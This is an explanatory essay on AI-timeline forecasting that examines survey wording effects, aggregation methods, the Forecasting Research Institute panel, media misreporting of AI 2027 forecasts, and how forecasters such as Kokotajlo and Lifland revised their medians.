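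The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people think of narrow, technical work when they read "task" and of a whole surgeon or teacher when they read "occupation". Quoting only one of the dates leaves out a large part of the result. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data and found that others had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date.

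### Asking for a probability or for a year

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years. The other half gave the number of years until the milestone reached a fixed probability. In principle these are two ways of describing the same curve, but the median answers for all tasks don't fit on one:

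| Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance: 5 years | Within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance: 20 years | Within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance: 50 years | Within 40 years: 50% |

The 50% date is 20 years away (2043) in one column and 40 years away (2063) in the other. The respondents came from the same population, so the wording probably caused the difference.

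For all occupations, the two wordings gave closer answers at 10%, the one probability where the medians can be compared. The median respondent put a 10% chance 40 years away when asked for years, and gave a 10% chance within 50 years when asked for probabilities. For a single job, retail salesperson, the wording again made a large difference. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for years put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

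Asking forecasters for probabilities instead of dates can produce earlier forecasts as well as later ones. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers when an AI with subjective experience would exist. Those given fixed dates and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 22% by 2030, compared with 8% for those given fixed probabilities and asked for dates. By 2050 both groups were at about 50%. A change between two surveys may therefore come from a change in wording, and no standard adjustment can remove that effect.

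The published curves from the 2023 survey combine both halves of the sample. This is probably fairer than choosing one wording, but it hides a disagreement of twenty years over the task date.

### What changes when someone else does the summary

Adamczewski also found problems with the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. In the worst cases it matched two and was far from the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Minimizing squared differences makes this more likely, because an error of five percentage points counts the same near 99% as near 50%.

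He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point. This matters for knowing what a particular respondent thinks, but it made very little difference to the combined result.

Changing the averaging made a much bigger difference. At each year, Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. The resulting curve reaches 50% at the median of the individual medians, so he was switching from one of the invented panel's two summaries to the other. He also merged the task and occupation answers into a single forecast:

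| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for all occupations where the original paper has 2116.)

The year 2843 comes from averaging respondents who disagree sharply, and doesn't reflect anyone's considered view of the 29th century. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities for all occupations cluster near zero and near 100%. Even in 2500, when most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, a substantial group is still far below. This group holds down the mean for centuries, much as the forecaster who says "never" keeps the invented panel's pool below 90%. The group doesn't affect the median once more than half of the respondents are nearly certain.

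This also makes the median curve narrower. It rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the mean of the task curves, and some of the difference comes from ignoring how extreme the outlying respondents are. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

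Grilo's more useful change, in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), was to show how much the experts disagree. The median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of the estimates range from 1% to 60%. For 2103 the median is 80%, and the middle half range from 25% to 100%, so at least a quarter of the respondents consider full automation by then certain. In a discussion of the piece, one reader said that such people didn't seem like real experts, and Grilo agreed that they were overconfident.

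Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than a single year. This is good advice. However, the merged forecast's median of 2073 falls between the answers to two different questions, and someone who sees only that date won't learn how heavily the researchers' answers depended on the word "occupation". The figures for 2048 and 2103 come from the fitted curves, and no respondent gave a forecast for those specific years.

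All of this describes opinion in 2023. It is still a good example of how surveys work, but it is a poor guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

One-off surveys can't show whether people have changed their minds or different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of view from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly every month since June 2025. The panel began with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

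For most quantities, panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, so the institute can measure both kinds of spread. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, using the share of American work hours that people will spend with help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert expects 18%, but there are three different ranges around that figure:

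| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| The middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% |
| The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% |
| The middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The top row measures only disagreement between panelists, and the middle row is a rough measure of a typical panelist's uncertainty. The pooled range includes both and is wider than either. Across all the questions that allowed panelists to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each panelist's own uncertainty and 51% came from disagreement between panelists, so a summary that shows only the panelists' medians would leave out about half of the variation.

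Murphy and colleagues build the pool by fitting a curve to each person's three percentiles and mixing the curves. Nobody gives an answer below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, so the tails depend on the type of curve. They warn that the results may be less reliable there, which matters most when using such a pool to estimate the chance of a very early or very late arrival.

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median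 expert gave an 80% probability. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Someone who held both median views would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Reading 2050 as the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI therefore makes the forecast look about seven years earlier.

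The panel has done less to forecast the automation of AI research directly. Its fourth wave, in late 2025, covered AI research and development, but the published highlights concern related measures such as coding tests, hiring and data centres, and give no date for a SAR or anything similar. The median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. This fits the wider pattern in Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most.

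In a smaller study, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Their answers show how much they expect automation to matter once it arrives, but not when they expect it to arrive.

### A share of votes or a probability

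One of the panel's results caused a dispute because the published summary reported a prediction about opinions as a probability. The panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

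On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Critics, including titotal, objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might put the candidate's chance of winning at 80% or 90%.

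How far apart the two numbers are depends on how well the panelists would agree in 2030. Write p for an expert's probability of rapid progress, a for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b for the share that would choose it if it didn't:

average expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The share equals the probability for every value of p only if a is 100% and b is zero, meaning everyone recognizes rapid progress when it happens and nobody mistakes anything else for it. If a is 90% and b is 5%, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of 21%. But if the descriptions are vague enough that a is 60% and b is 20%, the same answer corresponds to only 7.5%.

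Some experts may have given the most likely outcome rather than an average. If a is 90%, b is 5% and the probability is 21%, the most likely outcome is that 5% of the panel chooses "rapid", so an expert could reasonably answer 5%. The published number doesn't show which method the experts used.

People can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely digital minds were by 2040 and what their group's median answer would be. On average, AI research and policy experts predicted a median of 32%, but the actual median was 50%. They were predicting colleagues' current opinions, which should be easier to predict than their opinions in 2030.

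A co-author of the report defended the design on the grounds that no outside authority will announce in 2030 which scenario came true, so the institute needs the panel's later judgment to score forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy. The design is reasonable, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. The institute accepted the criticism of the wording and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

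A second complaint was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less than this had no separate option to choose. The author replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If respondents disagree that much about the present, some of the spread in their forecasts comes from that disagreement.

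Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about the panel's fifth wave, that the institute's blog post left out nuance found in the full report. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and so has an interest in how people describe them, but the advice to read the original question is sound.

### Groups whose members mostly agree

A panel of people with similar views can make the future look more predictable than any of its members think it is. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey about AGI. Among the 59 who allowed the organizers to publish their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033 and the mean was 2034. One reader estimated from a chart of the answers that the middle half of these dates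 ran from about 2032 to 2037.

Those five years measure disagreement between people, not how uncertain each person is. The middle half of Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) runs from about 2028 to 2036. The summit's respondents also gave dates for a 25% chance of AGI, mostly between 2028 and 2032. A lognormal curve with a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033 leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2046. A chart of medians shows almost none of that late probability.

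One reader of the results confused the two kinds of spread, arguing that the survey understated uncertainty because the AI Futures Project's individual forecasts for superintelligence covered more than a century. Another pointed out that each of those forecasts showed one person's uncertainty, while the survey showed the spread of many people's medians. The first reader then made a better comparison, with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle half of the medians ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered. People who go to a summit on existential risk have often chosen their careers because they expect powerful AI fairly soon.

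The AI Futures Project runs a yearly forecasting survey that anyone can take. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the combined forecast is the median of the participants' medians. For AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, the result was 2030. This is the middle opinion of a self-selected group, and it does not show how uncertain the participants were.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, is another common source of a single AGI date, and its definitions need particular care. A commenter on Grilo's article argued that a system that clearly wasn't a general intelligence could meet all the conditions of the site's AGI question. Another Metaculus question concerns the time from "weak" AGI to superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sports,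 psychotherapy and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. An AGI date attributed to Metaculus could therefore refer to milestones that are very far apart.

The choice of forecasters can affect a summary much more than the averaging method. The LEAP experts' median views in spring 2026 implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The forecasts were made half a year apart, but TED-AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI, so the difference in definitions makes the gap harder to explain. Even two groups of economists asked about the same three scenarios gave different answers. The median economist on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario 20% in February 2026, while the median economist in a separate survey that winter gave it 10%.

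## Reporting a wide forecast to readers

Most people encounter a forecast in a headline or a sentence of conversation, which is too short to describe a full distribution. The writer has to choose one or two numbers and hope readers interpret them correctly. The AI Futures Project has had more trouble with this than most forecasters, partly because it put a year in the title of its best-known work, AI 2027.

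### How a year got into the title

By the time AI 2027 came out in April 2025, every author's median was later than the year in the title. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though they considered 2027 the most likely year. The team had run a survey to choose the title. One author had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which would have avoided a lot of confusion.

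Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo said openly that the date in the title of AI 2027 might be too early. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he was now guessing 2028. But on the scenario's opening page, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess" and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", while also describing it as one of many possible futures. A reader could fairly take it as a prediction or as one possibility among many, and the title encouraged the first reading.

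The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two partly because a single ending might have made it look more confident than it was. The two endings show that the team was unsure about the outcome, but they don't show how unsure it was about the timing, because they share the same events through most of 2027.

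Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the scenario's name led people to focus on dates more than the team had anticipated. He was fairly happy with this, since he thinks many readers correctly concluded that AGI could come soon. Other readers fixated on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

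### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group released its new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported it as a delay to the end of the world. The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years".

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* is a typical example. It correctly described 2027 as the year the AI Futures Project had considered most likely for the automation of coding. It then gave the group's revised prediction for superintelligence as 2034 and reported "about a three-year delay". Superintelligence arrives in late 2027 in the scenario, so the article's own dates imply a delay of seven years. The three-year figure may have come from the group's announcement of its new model. An early version of the announcement said the new model's date for full coding automation was about three years later than the old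 model's, which the group later changed to three to five years. That figure compared two models' dates for coding automation, not superintelligence. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's dates were already later than 2027 when it published, so the reporter should have known not to measure the delay from 2027.

The size of the delay depends on which two numbers a reporter subtracts:

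| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Old modal year, Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
| Scenario's superintelligence date, the Independent's 2034 | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

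The first three rows show real changes of mind. The last two mix a mode with something else, so they would show a delay even if nobody had changed a forecast.

Modes move less than medians when a skewed forecast shifts. With a sigma of 1.0, moving A's median back by a year moves its mode by only about four and a half months. Lifland told AXRP that the group's own medians had moved back by roughly one to three years, but that the most likely years were still around 2028 or 2029. A reporter who consistently compared modes would therefore have made the opposite mistake and told readers that little had changed.

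In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that named five outlets and sorted their errors into three kinds. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the date the new model gives when every input is at its median. The same four also attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo. The site opened with Lifland's inputs because he was the model's first author, and a label next to the graphs identified them as his, but Kokotajlo is much better known.

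The group accepted part of the blame for the second error, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its correction includes a table with separate columns for the modal year, the median and the date from median inputs, and separate rows for the forecasters' final views and the outputs of the old and new models. This is the right layout, but only readers who already suspect a problem are likely to look for the table.

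The group's note in the scenario's foreword appeared more than a month before the new model came out, but it didn't prevent the mistake. The simplest change, and the one most likely to help, is that the website now opens with Kokotajlo's inputs, so visitors who ignore the label will at least attribute the forecast to the right person.

The group emailed each publication to ask for corrections. According to the AI Futures Project, only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error. A reader who had dealt with a similar case advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors instead of the general contact address.

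Coverage can also make a change look too small. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI was speeding up research by an amount the AI 2027 scenario had not expected until five months later. Two days later, the page summary of a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), misreported this as the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) being brought forward by five months. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved by about a year or more. In August he had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, but by November he and his co-authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027. The body of the story reported both claims correctly and included the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

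The group had left that condition and the word "likely" out of its own headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though both appear in the text below it. Forecasters who want newspapers to report the uncertainty should probably state it in their own titles first.

### Whether to name a year

Toby Ord thinks that even careful reporters can't adequately sum up a wide forecast in a single number. His essay for Forethought uses Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as an example. The curve's only distinctive feature is its peak, but Kokotajlo thought TED-AI was unlikely to arrive by then. The median is often a better choice, but it falls at an unremarkable point on the curve, and reporting it alone hides how wide the forecast is.

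Forecaster A has the same problem. If listeners hear "mid-2028" as "mid-2028, give or take a year", they will think A expects the SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2029. But A puts only 37% of the probability in that period and 63% outside it.

Single numbers can also make forecasters seem to disagree when they don't. Ord notes that people worried about AI tend to emphasize that it could transform the world within a few years, while more cautious people emphasize that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Both claims are true on his own distribution. Likewise, if B told one audience that there is a one-in-three chance of a SAR within three years, and told another that it will probably take longer than that, the audiences might well think they had heard from two different forecasters.

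Ord also worries about credibility. If 2027 passes quietly, he expects people who took AI 2027 for a firm prediction to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone else who warns about AI. One critic of the scenario made the same complaint more sharply, accusing the team of giving up its credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. An author replied that the team had asked this critic for advice early on, and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch.

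Another commenter doubted that the title mattered. They argued that if AI has advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, nobody will criticize the authors over the year, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. The events of 2026 have made this argument look better, since the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. But that doesn't show the title was a good idea, because every author thought 2027 was probably too early when they published, and the risk may have turned out well by luck.

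Lifland has defended setting the scenario in the modal year. He thinks this is fine if the year is between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The rule sounds generous, but strongly skewed forecasts can fail it. In a lognormal distribution, the percentile of the mode depends only on the spread:

chance of arrival by the mode = Φ(−σ)

With A's sigma of 1.0, the peak is at the 16th percentile, which just passes. If sigma is above about 1.04, the peak is below the 15th percentile. The less certain a forecaster is, the worse the peak is as a date for setting a scenario.

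A scenario with several authors also has to be plausible to each of them. A's forecast peaks in early 2027, but B sees only about a 5% chance of the SAR arriving that early. If they wrote a scenario together, both could reasonably endorse an arrival at the end of 2027, which is A's 40th percentile and B's 17th.

Scenarios also tend to predict early dates because they leave out unexpected delays. One commenter compared AI 2027 to planning a project. Someone who lists every step might get a total of four months and still expect the project to take six, because something unexpected usually goes wrong. The list is easier to discuss and criticize, but six months is the better forecast. Lifland described a related problem on AXRP. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance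 of happening at least once over two years. A scenario built from the most likely outcome for each month can therefore be unlikely as a whole, and so can its date.

### Two points on the curve

A forecaster who doesn't want to name a year could admit to having no idea. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's curve to a smart policymaker, who concludes that the event could happen anytime from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" leaves out some of the information but is much better than "4 years".

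A gives a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, which is enough to justify preparing for one, but a minister who hears only "no idea" may feel free to wait. Ord warns that ministers may treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Giving two dates with their probabilities is a reasonable compromise. Adamczewski's summary of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, gives a 20% chance that full automation will be possible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For readers who need something simpler, he suggests giving only the range and calling 2048 to 2103 the most likely period.

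The simpler version omits the fact that the range covers only 60% of the probability. A reader might conclude that nothing will happen before 2048, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. The same kind of summary for A would give March 2027 to mid-2031 as the most likely period. It would be far better to write that A thinks a SAR is unlikely (20%) by March 2027 and probable (80%) by mid-2031.

It is less clear how many numbers ordinary people will accept. In a discussion of Ord's essay, one reader suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, because American universities report admitted students' test scores in a similar way. Another replied that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. When friends asked him for a forecast, he had answered "it could well be between 2030 and 2040", and they seemed to find that uselessly vague.

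Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to understand, but "can't rule out" could mean anything from 2% to nearly 50%. Even B, the invented forecaster with the longer timeline, gives a 43% chance of a SAR before 2030, and "can't rule out" understates a chance that high. Adding the percentage would make the meaning clear and take only one more word.

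### Probability words and charts

Words such as "likely" and "probably" are easier to read than percentages, but they have no fixed meaning. When the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would "likely" arrive in 2027, one reader might have taken this to mean a 55% chance and another an 85% chance.

A reader of the group's January correction suggested choosing a fixed set of probability words and using them more consistently. This would help people who follow the group closely, but someone who reads a single forecast in a newspaper won't have seen the definitions, so it is safer to put the percentage next to the word.

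Where there is room for a chart, A could draw 20 dots along a line of dates, each representing a 5% chance. Eight would fall before the end of 2027, seven more by the end of 2030, three more by mid-2034, and two after that. Readers could estimate the chance by any deadline by counting the dots before it, without knowing what a percentile is.

A shaded range is riskier because readers can mistake its edge for a limit. If A shades the period from late 2026 to mid-2034, some readers may assume that a SAR can't come later, although A gives a later date a 10% chance. On the chart with dots, they would see two dots beyond mid-2034.

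Charts of how forecasts change over time should show the spread of each forecast as well as its median. The AI Futures Project plots its members' medians over time, with one line per person. A reader of the April 2026 update asked to see how the whole distributions had changed, or at least a list of the values. Plotting each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would show whether that person has become more certain, which medians alone can't show.

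### Statements for A and B

A written forecast should contain enough for a stranger to compare it with another one, and one probability that bears on a decision the readers face. Suppose that A and B both assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, and that their readers work at the company that wants its safety plan ready by the end of 2027. A could write:

> A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that can do all AI research without human researchers. As of 1 April 2026, I think there is a 10% chance that it arrives by late 2026, a 40% chance by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by mid-2028 (my median) and a 90% chance by mid-2034. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.

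The company needs the last sentence of the statement. For government officials, A might replace the end of 2027 with January 2029, when the presidential term ends. A puts the chance by then at 59%, and B puts it at 32%. The rest of the statement can stay the same for every audience.

If A and B publish as a team, they should give both medians before any combined figure:

> As of 1 April 2026, we disagree about when a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI that can do all AI research without human researchers, will arrive if nobody deliberately slows AI development. A's median is mid-2028, with 10th and 90th percentiles of late 2026 and mid-2034. B's median is late 2030, with 10th and 90th percentiles of mid-2027 and mid-2042. A gives a 40% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, and B gives 17%. Averaging our probabilities with equal weights gives a 29% chance by the end of 2027, a median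 of June 2029, and 10th and 90th percentiles of early 2027 and summer 2038.

The order matters because many people stop reading after the first date. If that date were June 2029, they would think A and B agreed on it, although A expects the SAR about a year earlier and B more than a year later. The team also has to name its averaging method, since someone who averaged the dates instead would get a slightly different median.

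Both statements are too long for a headline, so A and B should write one themselves rather than leave it to others. "AI could take over AI research by the end of 2027 but probably won't, forecasters say" would be accurate for both their probabilities, 40% and 17%. Although it includes a year, readers are unlikely to mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen by then.

A newspaper that had A's curve but not A's statement might run this instead:

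> AI will replace AI scientists in 2027, expert predicts

The year is A's most likely one, but A gives it a probability of only 26%. The headline has also lost the condition about slowdowns and the date of the forecast, and "replace AI scientists" could mean that companies have dismissed their staff, which A did not forecast. A month later, the same newspaper gets hold of the team's combined median:

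> Experts push back AI takeover of research by two years, to 2029

The first story used the mode of one person's forecast, and the second used the pooled median of two people's forecasts. Neither A nor B has changed a forecast, which readers can confirm most quickly from the forecasts' dates, both 1 April 2026.

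## Revising the distribution as evidence arrives

Forecaster A's median will not stay in mid-2028 for long. It might move because A sees new evidence about AI, because A corrects or replaces the model behind the forecast, or because months pass and no Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) appears. A chart of medians over time doesn't show which of these caused a given move, so a reader who wants to know whether AI is speeding up has to find the cause elsewhere.

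### When nothing happens

Suppose the end of 2027 comes, there is no SAR, and A has learned nothing else. A had put 40% of the probability before that date. A now has to remove it and scale up the other 60% to fill the whole distribution. If F(t) is A's original chance of arrival within t years, and s years have passed without a SAR, then:

chance of arrival within t years = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

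The new median is the date at which this formula gives 50%. A's original curve gave a 70% chance at that date.

| | On 1 April 2026 | At the end of 2027, with no SAR |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | late 2026 | April 2028 |
| Median | mid-2028 | about the start of 2030 |
| 90th percentile | mid-2034 | late 2036 |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 77% | 62% |

The median date has moved about a year and a half later, although A's view of how AI progress works has not changed. After 21 months of waiting, A's median remaining wait has fallen only from 27 months to about 25. By then the median date is moving about five weeks later with each month, because the early part of the distribution has passed and what remains is mostly the long tail.

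B's median moves by less, from late 2030 to about November 2031, because B had put only 17% probability on dates before the end of 2027. The gap between the medians therefore shrinks from 27 months to about 21, without either forecaster having persuaded the other.

In reality, A would learn a great deal in 21 months, because a SAR is unlikely to appear without warning. By late 2027, A would know whether AI was close to doing most research or still far from it. The calculation still helps estimate how much of a published revision could be due to the passage of time alone. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. If his April forecast had A's sigma of 1.0, nine months without AGI would have moved his median by less than four months. The other two years or so would then have come from evidence and changes to his models.

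### Changes a forecaster can see coming

If A expects to give a higher probability next month for a SAR by the end of 2030, A should give the higher probability now. For a coherent forecaster, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it. A's figures satisfy this. A gives a 40% chance that the SAR arrives by the end of 2027, in which case the probability for 2030 becomes 100%, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case the probability falls to 62%. The weighted average is 77%, the same as A's original probability for 2030.

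The median doesn't have this property. In the 60% of cases with no SAR, it moves to the start of 2030. In the other 40%, it is replaced by a known arrival date, on average about a year after April 2026. The weighted average of these dates is five months later than today's median. So A can predict that the median will tend to drift later without making a reasoning error, because the distribution is skewed. The probability for a fixed date is therefore a better test of whether a forecaster's views drift predictably.

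Large swings in that probability are not suspicious in themselves. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes between now and the day the answer is known should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. At 40%, that is 0.24, or 24 moves of ten percentage points. A long run of moves in the same direction would be suspicious, as would a large move in response to news the forecaster should have expected.

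The same principle helps with weak evidence. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project noted that some researchers at AI companies were predicting automated research sooner than it did. People often dismiss such predictions as hype, but the group replied that if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder (AC) was possible by 2029, that would have been a pretty good reason to doubt it. It follows that finding people there who do think so is evidence that an AC is possible by then, though it may be very weak evidence if nearly everyone expected to find some.

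### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions

The forecasts below are medians, sorted by milestone. The AGI forecasts from 2025 are roughly comparable with the later ones for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the group now uses as its definition of AGI.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | end of 2029 | 2033 |
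| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| AC | January 2026 | late 2029 | early or mid-2032 |
| AC | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | about the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

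(The group's own posts differ on whether Eli Lifland's AC median at the start of 2026 was early or mid-2032.)

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later during 2025, for partly different reasons. According to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 record, Lifland's July change followed corrections to the AI 2027 timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, which he called "downlift". His November change followed early results from the group's new model. Much of his shift therefore came from changes to models, while Kokotajlo put more emphasis on events, saying in November that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

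Even the forecaster can find it hard to tell whether a forecast changed because of new arguments or new events. When Kokotajlo first moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. He added that the argument probably convinced him because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, had already shaped his intuitions.

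He moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly endorsed. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. For instance, AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks half of the time by August. Instead, the length of task that AI could complete half of the time had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. The forecasts moved later even though progress had sped up, because the forecasters had given some probability to a much larger acceleration that didn't happen.

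The new December 2025 model also gave later dates for coding automation. The AI Futures Project attributed this in significant part to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was automated. That assumption looked the most wrong eleven months later.

In April 2026 both forecasters moved their estimates earlier, mainly because METR's time-horizon data showed faster growth than they had expected. The group also cited annualized sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Time passing can only push a median later, so this move had to come from evidence or a change to the model. The group began its post by reminding readers that it had promised to update "in both directions".

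In August the AI Futures Project said that its timelines "haven't changed much" and had become slightly shorter. That is fair for Lifland, whose AC median moved about half a year. Kokotajlo's moved about seven months, but the date was already close, so his median wait fell from 27 months to 15 in four and a half months. Some of this movement may not reflect a change of view, since the group also decided in August that its dates would assume no deliberate slowdown.

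### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November 2026 revision was much larger, mainly because of a study METR published on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

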